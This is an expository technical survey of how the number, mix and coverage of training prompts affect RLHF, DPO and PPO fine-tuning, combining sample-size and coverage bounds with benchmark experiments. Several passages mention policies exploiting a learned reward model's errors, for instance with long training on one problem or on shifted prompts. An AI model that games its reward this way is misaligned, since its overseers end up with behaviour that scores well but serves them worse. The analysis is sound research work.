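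Suppose the assistant has one feature for asking about vague requests and another for replying in the customer's language, each with a true coefficient of 2. If every training prompt is in English, no two responses to a training prompt differ in the second feature. The gradient with respect to the second coefficient is then zero for any $\theta$, so gradient training that starts from the reference policy leaves that coefficient at 0. Now suppose a customer writes in Spanish, and the reference policy gives equal probability to two responses, only one of them in Spanish. The assistant scores 1.00 on this request, while the best policy scores 1.43.

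Li and colleagues first assume full coverage, meaning that, averaged over the source, the features vary by at least some amount $\sigma > 0$ in every direction, whatever $\theta$ is. With enough prompts, $V_S$ is then very likely to be invertible. When it is, the gradient can vanish only at $\theta = \theta^*$, so the empirical optimum is exactly the true one. A finite sample is enough for exact recovery because the rewards contain no noise. The problem resembles solving linear equations, where having as many independent equations as unknowns is enough to determine the solution.

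The theorem guarantees this with probability $1-\delta$ when

$$n > \frac{128\,C^4}{\sigma^2}\left(\log\frac1\delta + d\,\log\frac{432\,R\,C^5}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $C$ limits the length of the feature vectors and $R$ is the radius of the region searched for $\theta$. The requirement is far from tight. With 20 features, $C = 1$, $R = 3$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the largest possible $\sigma$ is 1/20, and even then the formula demands 13.6 million prompts. If each prompt instead touches one of 20 equally common directions, 117 prompts are enough to touch them all with 95% probability.

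The paper's first simulation has this structure, with 20 directions, one of them rarer than the rest. For each setting, Li and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of prompts and counted how often a sample touched every direction, since the theory says that recovery then follows automatically. They did not train a policy. They report that the chance of missing a direction falls exponentially with $n$, as the theorem predicts. The rarest direction largely determines how many prompts are needed. If only 1% of prompts touch it, a sample needs 299 prompts to include it with 95% probability.

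### Partial coverage

A real sample of prompts is unlikely to touch every direction. For this case, Li and colleagues assume that any feature vector, including one from a new prompt, splits into a part that the training prompts cover and a small remainder:

$$\phi(x,y) = V_S\,b_S(x,y) + r_S(x,y), \qquad \|r_S(x,y)\| \le \varepsilon_n = O(1/n).$$

Under this condition, the suboptimality gap shrinks at a rate of about $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors. The proof bounds how much the learned policy's score on any prompt can change when one training prompt is swapped for another, a property called stability. A swap changes the gradient of the objective by at most an amount proportional to $1/n$, so the optimum for the old sample is nearly optimal for the new one. The coverage condition ensures that two near-optima score similarly on every prompt. A general theorem about stable procedures then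 bounds the generalization gap.

Li and colleagues call the rate independent of dimension because $d$ doesn't appear in it. But the constant depends on the eigenvalues of $V_S$, and it becomes large if the training prompts barely cover some direction. Because the features have bounded length, their total variance is also bounded, so the constant grows at least in proportion to the number of directions covered.

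The condition on the remainder is strong. In the Spanish example, the remainder keeps its full length until the first non-English prompt enters the sample and then drops to zero, rather than shrinking gradually like $1/n$. Even so, one missing direction adds little to the average loss. If a share $q$ of requests involves it, the expected loss is $0.434\,q\,(1-q)^n$, which never exceeds about $0.16/n$, because a direction that many requests involve is also likely to appear in the sample.

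The loss becomes noticeable when there are many rare directions. Suppose 1,000 of them each occur in one request out of 10,000, together making up a tenth of the requests. A sample of 10,000 prompts has a 37% chance of missing each one, and the expected loss is 0.016, a thousand times the expected loss from one such direction. Whether natural prompts have such a long tail of separate directions or mostly reuse a few common ones is an empirical question.

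The second simulation, which like the first involves no language model, tests partial coverage with synthetic features confined to 24 or 32 directions. Each prompt has two responses and touches one direction. Li and colleagues varied $n$ from 7 to 22, so some directions always went untouched, and measured the suboptimality gap on 15,000 test prompts. The gap fell roughly as $n^{-1/2}$, but $n^{-1/2}$ changes by a factor of only 1.8 over this range, so the results can hardly distinguish the predicted rate from others.

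The paper also covers policies that have not been trained all the way to the optimum. After $T$ steps, the gap has an additional term of order $T^{-1/4}$ for gradient ascent on the whole sample and $T^{-1/8}$ for updates on one random prompt at a time. Shrinking this term to $n^{-1/2}$ takes about $n^2$ steps with the first method and $n^4$ with the second. For 10,000 prompts, the second method needs about $10^{16}$ steps, whereas InstructGPT was trained on 256,000 episodes. The direction of the effect may be more informative than the rates, because standard stability bounds for problems of this kind get worse with longer training, while this one improves. It improves because every optimum of the empirical objective agrees with $\theta^*$ in the directions that the prompts cover.

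### How precisely a sample measures a policy

Tang and colleagues bound a different quantity, the error in a policy's measured score, and don't require linear rewards. They suppose that developers draw $n$ prompts, sample $K$ responses to each from the policy, and average the reward minus $\beta$ times the log ratio. The reward lies between 0 and 1, and the log ratio is clipped to lie between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. Each term therefore falls in an interval of length $1+2\beta\tau$, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, limits the sampling error. With probability at least $1-\delta$ it is at most

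$$(1+2\beta\tau)\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

In the middle factor, the 1 comes from the choice of prompts and the $1/\sqrt K$ from the randomness of the responses. With $n = 10{,}000$, $K = 4$, $\beta = 0.05$, $\tau = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $1+2\beta\tau$ equals 2, and the prompts contribute 0.030 and the responses 0.015, for a total of about 0.044. Sampling more responses per prompt reduces only the responses' contribution, so even infinitely many would leave a total of 0.030.

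| Prompts | Responses per prompt | $\tau$ | Policy | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 | 10 | fixed in advance | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 10 | fixed in advance | 0.037 |
| 40,000 | 1 | 10 | fixed in advance | 0.030 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 100 | fixed in advance | 0.244 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 10 | chosen from 20 checkpoints | 0.060 |

If every response costs the same and prompts are free, the bound is smallest with one response per prompt. The table shows why: 40,000 responses to different prompts give a tighter bound than 160,000 responses to 10,000 prompts. In practice, a model has to process a new prompt before answering it, and can reuse that work for further responses. With a cost $c_{\text{prompt}}$ for each prompt and $c_{\text{response}}$ for each response, Tang and colleagues find that the best number is

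$$K^* = \max\left\{1,\ \left(\frac{c_{\text{prompt}}}{c_{\text{response}}}\right)^{2/3}\right\}.$$

For short questions with long answers, $K^*$ is 1. If the prompt is a long document and processing it takes eight times as much compute as generating an answer, $K^*$ is 4. The formula can also include the cost of obtaining a prompt, so if one new prompt costs as much as 27 responses, developers should sample nine responses per prompt.

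A refinement accounts for how much scores actually vary. It replaces the formula inside the maximum with the square root of the product of the cost ratio and the ratio of between-response variance to between-prompt variance. With equal costs and nine times as much variance between responses as between prompts, $K^*$ is about 3. Both rules are for measuring a given policy. Training may need more responses per prompt for other reasons. GRPO, for example, can't learn anything from a single response.

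The factor $1+2\beta\tau$ grows as the threshold $\tau$ allows larger log ratios. With $\tau = 100$, the factor is 11 and the bound rises to 0.244. A lower threshold gives a smaller bound but distorts the KL penalty more. Tang and colleagues balance the two effects by minimizing the sum of the sampling bound and the distortion. At the minimum, the share of responses with log ratios beyond the threshold equals twice the sampling bound without its factor $1+2\beta\tau$, or 4.4% in the example. They call setting $\tau$ from the same sample a heuristic, because the theorem takes $\tau$ as fixed. A threshold of 10 may also clip many log ratios that are not extreme. For one task, for example, Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 10 nats, which meant an *average* log ratio of about 10.

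### The price of choosing after seeing the data

All but the last line of the table assume that the developers fixed the policy before drawing the prompts. If they instead measure several policies on one sample and keep the highest scorer, they tend to select one whose score is too high by luck. Tang and colleagues account for this with a PAC-Bayes bound, which replaces $\log(4/\delta)$ in the formula with

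$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \log(8/\delta).$$

Here $P$ is a probability distribution over policies, chosen before seeing the sample, and $Q$ is another, chosen afterwards. The divergence between them compares distributions over a model's parameters, so it is unrelated to the penalty in $J$. When developers pick one of $M$ saved checkpoints and $P$ gives each the same probability, the divergence is $\log M$. Choosing among 20 checkpoints raises the bound to 0.060, and choosing among 1,000 raises it only to 0.073.

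This calculation requires checkpoints that do not depend on the sample, so it covers selecting a checkpoint on held-out prompts. Training on the sample selects from many more possible policies, because every update depends on the sample. In the example, the bound reaches 2, the full range of the score, once $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is about 8,900 nats. For a model with 8 billion parameters whose contributions add up, that is about a millionth of a nat per parameter. A bound below 0.1 would require a divergence of at most 17 nats, about the same as for selecting one of 28 million fixed candidates.

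Tang and colleagues derive a formula for the divergence that training by stochastic gradient descent produces, but the formula adds a term for every parameter. It also assumes that the objective curves in every direction around the optimum, whereas a network with more parameters than training responses has many directions in which the training score doesn't change at all. Li and colleagues' theory allows for such flat directions but assumes fixed linear features, and a network's features change during training.

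For a large network, these results are mostly useful for evaluation. Developers can hold some prompts out of training and apply the bound for a fixed policy to them, however large the network is. That bound is cautious because it uses only the range of the scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 between prompts and 0.3 between responses to the same prompt, the usual 95% margin of error in the example is about 0.005, compared with 0.044 from the bound. The full bound of Tang and colleagues also includes terms for clipping distortion and errors in the learned reward, and using more prompts doesn't reduce those terms.

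### Experiments with a learned reward or preference pairs

Testing a finished policy on held-out prompts measures how well it generalizes, but not how many training prompts it needed. Several experiments have varied the number of training prompts, although their results are benchmark scores rather than $J$ on new prompts from the same source.

*Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the training of a family of open models, tested a version of DPO that divides each log ratio by the length of the response. Performance improved on several benchmarks as the number of distinct prompts grew. Another experiment added pairs without adding prompts. It used UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each of its 64,000 prompts and so allows up to six pairs per prompt. Expanding the dataset from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 left average performance about the same and slightly lowered the scores on three benchmarks.

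Together, the two results suggest that the gains came from new prompts and not just from more training rows. They fit the sampling theory, in which more responses to old prompts can't replace new prompts. The fit is loose, though, because DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, and building more pairs from the same four responses adds no new text.

Whether new prompts help depends on their content. *Tulu 3* found that prompts the model had not seen during supervised fine-tuning were slightly better for DPO than prompts it had. Yet adding unseen prompts from WildChat to the best mixture for the 8-billion-parameter model lowered its average score from 62.27 to 61.55. Adding prompts from another collection changes the mixture's proportions as well as its size, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of sampling more prompts from one source.

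Yin, Fu and colleagues (*Where and What to Reward?*, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on random subsets of UltraFeedback prompts. They used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, with an existing reward model and no KL penalty. In the table, the AlpacaEval 2 score is the share of open-ended requests on which a judge model prefers the policy's answer to a baseline's, adjusted for length. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition math problems, and HumanEval tests programming.

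| Training prompts | PPO iterations | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 4.3 | 71.6 | 58.5 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 34.8 | 76.4 | 83.5 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 46.4 | 78.6 | 80.5 |
| 5,000 | 60 | 61.2 | 79.2 | 82.3 |

The quality of open-ended responses kept rising with the number of prompts, while 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gain in mathematics and all of the gain in programming. Yin and colleagues point out that they fixed the number of passes over the data, so policies trained on more prompts also received more updates. We can't tell from this experiment whether the 1,000-prompt run would have improved on AlpacaEval or begun to exploit the reward model's errors if it had continued for 60 iterations.

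### Experiments with a checkable reward

The results look very different when a program can check the answer. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, with GRPO and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They filled each batch with 128 copies of one problem and sampled eight responses per copy.

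| Training problems | MATH500 | Average of six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| 1 | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| 2 | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| 1,209 | 73.6 | 35.9 |

Training on 7,500 problems gave an average of 36.7, barely higher than training on two. The single problem in the table was not unusual, since almost every problem tried alone raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points or more. The exceptions were problems so hard that the model rarely earned a reward.

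Accuracy on the training problem approached 100% within 100 steps, but test scores kept improving. With one training problem, the average test score rose by another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. After more than a million sampled responses, the policy's reasoning on the training problem turned into an unreadable mixture of languages that still contained the correct calculation. Its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate.

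A bound based on the number of prompts is uninformative at $n = 1$. The coverage theory is somewhat more useful because it counts directions instead, and in the model of Li and colleagues, a single prompt with $m$ possible responses can cover up to $m-1$ of them. A mathematics problem has an enormous number of possible solutions, which differ in ways that matter for other problems too, such as whether they check a calculation or state the answer clearly. This explanation is speculative because nobody has measured which directions the problem covered.

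Much of the improvement probably came from abilities that the base model already had. It could already almost solve one of the best training problems, a calculation of wind pressure on a sail. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gain from some problems to correcting the format of answers, and find that format correction explains a similarly large part of the gain from the full set. In another run, they removed the reward and trained only with a term that encourages varied responses, which raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points. A high test score after training on one problem is therefore weak evidence that the problem taught the model much mathematics.

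Results from larger prompt sets also suggest that the benefit of more prompts depends on what the test measures. Yin and colleagues trained on 5,000 questions from many fields, using a model to check the final answers. They compared the result with General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained on 46 times as many questions from the same collection. The two scored similarly on MATH500, at 77.6 and 77.0, but General-Reasoner-4B led by 50.0 to 38.9 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The training recipes differed, so the number of questions may not account for the whole gap.

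The type of reward explains less of the contrast than one might expect. On the same 5,000 mathematics problems, replacing the checker with a learned reward model lowered the MATH500 score only from 79.8 to 78.8. But those runs used each problem about 15 times, while Wang and colleagues sampled responses to one problem over a million times. With that much repetition, a checker could still reward only correct final answers, but a policy trained on a learned reward would have a million chances to find a response that the reward model overrates.

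## Can a reward learned on one set of prompts be used on another?

Labelled prompts are harder to get than unlabelled ones because each needs at least two responses and someone to compare them. Developers may already have thousands of unlabelled prompts in a log. PPO can train on these because a reward model scores its responses, whereas plain DPO needs a labelled pair for each prompt. Developers could use a reward model to label pairs of sampled responses for DPO, but they would then depend on the reward model just as they do with PPO.

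InstructGPT and Anthropic's 2022 assistant were both fine-tuned with a learned reward on prompts that had no preference labels, but these prompts probably resembled the labelled ones. InstructGPT's unlabelled prompts came from customers, as did some of its labelled prompts, and Anthropic's came from a model that imitated human queries.

*Nemotron-Cascade*, a recipe from December 2025, uses only prompts from the reward model's preference dataset in its RLHF stage, because prompts unlike those often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. The stage also leaves out mathematics and competitive programming prompts, for which programs check the answers in later stages. When an early experiment kept the mathematics prompts, performance on the AIME 2025 competition problems fell by 2%.

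However, matching the prompts doesn't guarantee a suitable reward. The RLHF stage lowered one 8-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval from 66.3 to 45.5. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit constraints such as word limits. *Nemotron-Cascade* attributes the drop mainly to the similarity between the training prompts and IFEval's, and adds that the reward model gave higher scores for qualities that can conflict with strict constraints.

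### How much a reward error can grow

Let $e(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)$ be the learned reward minus the true reward. Tang and colleagues bound the policy's average error using only the size of the errors on labelled data. For a given policy, $J$ has the same KL penalty under both rewards, so the two values of $J$ differ by the average error:

$$J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J_{r^*}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\,e(x,y).$$

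Here $\rho$ can be the training prompts or the prompts in use. We can rewrite the right-hand side as an average over labelled data, where prompts come from $\rho_{\text{label}}$ and, in this theory, responses come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Each error then needs the weight

$$w(x,y) = \frac{\rho(x)}{\rho_{\text{label}}(x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the root mean squares, so

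$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{label}}[w\,e]\big| \;\le\; \underbrace{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{label}}[w^2]}}_{\text{coverage coefficient } C}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{label}}[e^2]}.$$

The coverage coefficient is 1 when the policy is judged on the same prompts and responses as the reward model, and larger otherwise. Tang and colleagues then split it into a prompt factor and a response factor, $C \le C_{\text{prompt}}\,C_{\text{resp}}$. Each factor is the root mean square of one of the ratios in $w$, and the response factor uses the prompt on which this value is largest:

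$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \sqrt{\sum_x \frac{\rho(x)^2}{\rho_{\text{label}}(x)}}, \qquad C_{\text{resp}} = \sup_x \sqrt{\sum_y \frac{\pi(y|x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}}.$$

Suppose coding prompts make up 5% of the labelled prompts and 40% of the training prompts, and the mix within each kind stays the same. A coding prompt then has weight $0.40/0.05 = 8$ and any other prompt has weight $0.60/0.95 \approx 0.63$. The prompt factor is

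$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \sqrt{0.05\times 8^2 + 0.95\times 0.63^2} \approx 1.89.$$

If the root-mean-square error on labelled data is 0.1 and the policy still responds like the reference, the average error on the training prompts is at most 0.189. The average reaches 0.189 when the error is 0.42 on every coding response and 0.03 on every other response. If the reward model instead overrated every response by 0.1, the average error would be 0.1 for any mix of prompts.

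The response factor can be much larger. For a prompt with two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, a policy that gives one of them a probability of 0.9 has a response factor of only 1.28. But the factor is always at least $e^{k/2}$, where $k$ is the average KL divergence. At 10 nats, the target Ziegler and colleagues set for one task, it is at least 148. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1 in this theory, so no error can exceed 1, and the split bound at 10 nats is informative only if the root-mean-square error is below 0.007. With a larger error, choosing better-matched prompts can't make the bound useful for such a policy.

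Tang and colleagues acknowledge that developers also can't calculate the root-mean-square error from ordinary preference labels. One reason is that the bound counts prompt offsets as errors, which can't be inferred from preferences.

The problem is more basic if $\rho_{\text{label}}$ is the finite list of labelled prompts. Any training prompt outside the list, even a reworded version of a listed prompt, then has $\rho_{\text{label}}(x) = 0$, so its weight and the prompt factor are infinite. The theorem assumes this doesn't happen. One way to satisfy the assumption is to treat the list as a sample from a wider population that includes the training prompts. The error term is then measured over that population, so a good fit to the listed prompts isn't enough.

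The other way is to assume that prompts share features. If the reward model's error depended only on whether a prompt was about coding, we could apply the bound to coding and non-coding prompts as two groups, and the factor of 1.89 would hold even if no exact prompt appeared in both sets. The factor would still be infinite if none of the labelled prompts were about coding.

Liu and colleagues use a coefficient that allows for shared features more generally. For each reward model in a given class, they take the average error in reward differences where the policy is judged and divide it by the root-mean-square error in reward differences on the dataset. The coefficient is the largest of these ratios. Prompt offsets cancel because the coefficient uses only reward differences. It can also remain finite for entirely new prompts, as long as no reward model in the class could fit the labelled data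 perfectly and still be wrong on the new prompts.

### Why more labels may not be enough

If a reward model can't represent the true reward exactly, some error remains however many comparisons are collected. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) studies this case with a fixed prompt distribution and a policy whose responses change during training. With unlimited labels, the reward model converges to the best fit on the SFT model's responses, but a different fit would generally be best on the current policy's responses.

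A reward model that cannot fit every prompt learns a compromise that depends on the mix of labelled prompts. Suppose its only parameter is the reward gap between a long answer and a short one, and it must use the same gap on every prompt. The true gap is +1 on ordinary prompts and −1 on coding prompts. If 5% of the labelled prompts are about coding, the learned gap approaches 0.89 as the number of comparisons grows. If 40% were about coding, as in the prompts used to train the policy, it would approach 0.19. The policy therefore trains on a reward that strongly favours long answers, although they are only slightly better on average for its training prompts. A reward model with separate parameters for coding would learn both gaps correctly from either mix.

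Ackermann and colleagues correct for the change in responses by refitting the reward model to the existing labels with a new weight on each comparison's loss. The weight is the two responses' joint probability under the current policy divided by their joint probability under the SFT model. In tests on summarization and chatbot tasks, this outperformed standard PPO and DPO. They assume that the prompt distribution stays the same, so the prompt's probability cancels from the weight and the method doesn't correct a prompt shift.

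### A guarantee for new prompts

Liu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for policies judged on new prompts. It covers their own algorithm, which adds to the DPO loss a term for imitating the preferred responses, and it assumes that the reward class contains the true reward. Let $d_0$ be the original prompt distribution and $d_1$ the new one. Let $g(x)$ be the shortfall on prompt $x$, meaning the difference between the highest possible expected reward and the learned policy's. The shortfall can't be negative, so

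$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_1}\,g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0}\left[\frac{d_1(x)}{d_0(x)}\,g(x)\right] \le C_\infty\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0}\,g(x), \qquad C_\infty = \sup_x\frac{d_1(x)}{d_0(x)}.$$

The average shortfall under $d_0$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt N$ with $N$ comparisons, so the shortfall under $d_1$ shrinks at the same rate but can be up to $C_\infty$ times as large. In the coding example, $C_\infty = 8$, so an average shortfall of 0.02 on the original prompts could become 0.16 on the new ones if all of it came from coding.

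For new prompts that are 40% coding, the table shows how both factors grow as coding becomes rarer in the original or labelled prompts.

| Coding share before the shift | $C_{\text{prompt}}$ (Tang and colleagues) | $C_\infty$ (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.12 | 2 |
| 5% | 1.89 | 8 |
| 1% | 4.05 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 12.7 | 400 |

The numbers in the two columns multiply different quantities, a root-mean-square reward error and an average shortfall, so a larger number in the last column doesn't mean a weaker bound.

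The guarantee compares the learned policy with one that is best on every prompt. Such a policy always exists in the paper's policy class, which excludes only policies that use responses the reference can't produce. If prompts share parameters so that improving the policy on one can worsen it on another, the learned policy's average shortfall may never approach zero, however many comparisons it learns from.

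To check whether $C_\infty$ is finite in practice, Liu and colleagues compared their training prompts with two benchmarks of open-ended requests, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. They used an OpenAI model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that places similar texts near each other. They then plotted every prompt along the two directions in which the training embeddings varied most. They concluded from these plots that the condition approximately holds for both of their training sets, one of which was UltraFeedback.

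The plots can show a large gap in coverage, but they can't show that coverage is good. They leave out 1,534 dimensions, and the two that remain describe how the training prompts differ from each other, not how the benchmark prompts differ from them. If every training prompt were in English, neither axis would be likely to separate languages, so a Spanish request could appear among English ones on the same topic. $C_\infty$ also depends on frequencies, so a region with a few training prompts and many benchmark prompts looks covered in a scatter plot but may have a large density ratio. Finally, two prompts can have similar embeddings but need different answers, such as a harmful request and a harmless one in almost the same words.

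The benchmark results are more direct evidence. Training on UltraFeedback raised the reference model's MT-Bench score from 5.09 to 7.28 with DPO and to 7.38 with the method of Liu and colleagues. So the improvement carried over to MT-Bench's prompts, although the scores don't measure how much those prompts differ from UltraFeedback's.

### Comparing preference datasets

Ivison and colleagues tested how much the choice of preference data matters by running DPO on 14 datasets, starting each time from the same 13-billion-parameter SFT model. They counted two ways of scoring UltraFeedback as separate datasets. The last column averages the three categories shown plus factual knowledge, reasoning and coding.

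| Dataset | Source | Rows | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| SHP-2 | Web | 500,000 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| StackExchange | Web | 500,000 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| PRM800k | Human | 6,949 | 54.7 | 91.9 | 43.4 | 56.9 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Human | 20,465 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
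| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Human | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | Human | 9,686 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Human | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | Human | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | Synthetic | 19,465 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| Capybara | Synthetic | 7,563 | 57.5 | 91.5 | 46.1 | 57.2 |
| Orca | Synthetic | 12,859 | 57.9 | 90.5 | 46.2 | 57.2 |
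| Nectar | Synthetic | 180,099 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback, overall scores | Synthetic | 60,908 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, scores by aspect | Synthetic | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

The averages range from 51.5 to 61.0. Dataset size explains little of the difference, since HelpSteer matched HH-RLHF with about a seventeenth of the rows. Truthfulness and instruction following improved most, while factual knowledge stayed within a point of the SFT model. The best dataset combined varied prompts with separate judgements of qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Ivison and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preferences matters more than the quality of the responses.

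The comparison can't isolate the effect of prompts, because the datasets also differ in their responses and labels. Only the last two rows have nearly the same prompts but different labels, and their averages differ by 0.7 points.

This is especially important for the two Chatbot Arena datasets, which lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 and 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest that Arena volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. But the person who writes a prompt on Chatbot Arena also votes on the answers, so someone who asks for explicit text is probably more likely to vote for the model that provides it. The volunteers may have unusual tastes, or they may write prompts on which many people would prefer compliance to refusal. The models that supplied the answers could also matter.

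HH-RLHF is evidence that the prompts alone don't explain the drop in safety, because it contains many attempts to provoke harm, yet training on it slightly raised safety. The training method also affects the size of the drop. With the 2023 Arena data, PPO scored 79.4 on safety and DPO scored 67.3, although both used the same prompts and labels. Having a second group of people judge the same pairs of Arena responses would help separate the effect of the voters' preferences from that of the prompts.

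### Changing only the training prompts

PPO allows a cleaner test, because developers can keep the same reward model and change only the training prompts. Ivison and colleagues trained reward models of two sizes, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each on two sets of labels, for four models in total. One set came from UltraFeedback alone, and the other from a mixture of six datasets that added mathematics, programming and safety data.

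They first kept UltraFeedback's prompts for PPO and changed only the reward model. The mixture raised the smaller reward model's score from 61.0 to 79.8 on RewardBench, a set of preferred and rejected responses for testing reward models. But the resulting policy did slightly worse, averaging 61.6 instead of 62.2. With the 70-billion-parameter reward model, the mixture lowered the policy's average from 62.8 to 61.8. Coverage can explain this, because when UltraFeedback supplied both the labels and the training prompts, the prompt factor was already 1, and labels on other kinds of prompt couldn't improve it.

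Next, they targeted GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems on which the SFT model scored 46%. They ran PPO on GSM8K's training questions, on math prompts from various datasets, or on 20,000 random UltraFeedback prompts. The GSM8K questions worked well with both 70-billion-parameter reward models, and the best policy reached 62%.

With the smaller UltraFeedback reward model, training on either set of mathematical prompts gave worse results than training on UltraFeedback's prompts, even though the test was mathematical. The larger UltraFeedback reward model and the smaller mixture model also did poorly on the varied mathematical prompts. Using training prompts closer to the test prompts therefore helped only when the reward model could score the answers well enough.

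Ivison and colleagues also tried to improve the policy across all tasks. They added 20,000 math prompts and 20,000 coding prompts to the UltraFeedback prompts and drew 60,908 from the combined pool, so about 40% of the prompts drawn were new ones.

| Reward model | Average, UltraFeedback prompts | Average, mixed prompts | GSM8K, UltraFeedback | GSM8K, mixed | Coding, UltraFeedback | Coding, mixed |
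|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 62.2 | 61.9 | 53.0 | 54.5 | 47.7 | 47.8 |
| 13B, mixture | 61.6 | 60.9 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 46.8 | 43.8 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 62.8 | 62.4 | 58.0 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 48.4 |
| 70B, mixture | 61.8 | 61.1 | 51.5 | 52.0 | 46.1 | 44.9 |

All four averages fell, though by less than a point. Ivison and colleagues think UltraFeedback was already varied enough to train mathematics and coding, so the additions mainly reduced the weight on other tasks. Coverage doesn't explain the coding scores. Both mixture reward models were trained on StackExchange's programming questions, but their policies lost 3.0 and 1.2 points on coding, while those trained with the UltraFeedback reward models gained slightly. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the StackExchange labels are noisy, in which case a wider range of labelled prompts may not help.

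The mixed prompts lowered scores much more when the policy was instead an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. With a 70-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model, the policy averaged 65.8 after PPO on UltraFeedback's prompts but only 58.9 after PPO on the mixed ones, below the 61.3 it had before PPO. Reasoning fell from 60.8 to 40.6 and truthfulness from 72.8 to 62.4. The paper offers no specific explanation. The policy may have exploited reward errors on the new prompts, or the optimization may have failed for another reason, since the run reused the settings chosen for the older model.

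Ivison and colleagues rank preference data as the most important choice and policy training prompts as the least important. That ranking may understate the overall influence of prompts, because replacing a preference dataset also replaces its prompts.

### Matching the reward model to the policy

A reward model's benchmark score poorly predicts whether the model will work in a particular training run. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results after RLHF. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark and investigated when its scores predict the quality of the trained policy.

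One study ran PPO with 17 reward models, always starting from the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 SFT model and using prompts from the Tulu 3 preference data. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO version, provided the reward models matched the policy and its prompts.

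Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts or built from different starting models. The prompts differed when the reward model was trained only on Skywork, a different preference dataset. Building the reward model from a different starting model, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct, had the stronger effect. Many of the highest-scoring reward models had this second mismatch and often failed to improve the policy. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't remove the gap.

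The Skywork result supports the concern about prompt shift, but Skywork's responses and labels also differ from Tulu's, so the result can't be attributed to the prompts alone. The coverage coefficient depends only on the distributions of prompts and responses, so it doesn't include the effect of the starting model. Two reward models with the same coverage and the same error on labelled data can make different errors on unfamiliar responses because they started from different models.

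The benchmark was much more informative about best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 responses and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results on seven tasks. The prompts in those tasks also differed from the reward models' labelled prompts, so a prompt shift alone didn't make the scores useless.

One reason may be that best-of-16 sampling can't move far from the SFT model. If the reward model never gives two responses the same score, the response factor relative to that model is $16/\sqrt{31} \approx 2.9$, whatever the reward model prefers. PPO has no such fixed limit, so it can move towards responses on which the reward model's errors are much larger. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers who use PPO to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe in their own setup instead of downloading the model.

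## What does the trained model do on kinds of prompts the dataset leaves out?

Training code usually logs the KL divergence between the policy and the reference, measured only on the training prompts. The model's answers to other prompts can change a lot even when this value is low, so developers who take a low value as a sign that the model has changed little may be wrong.

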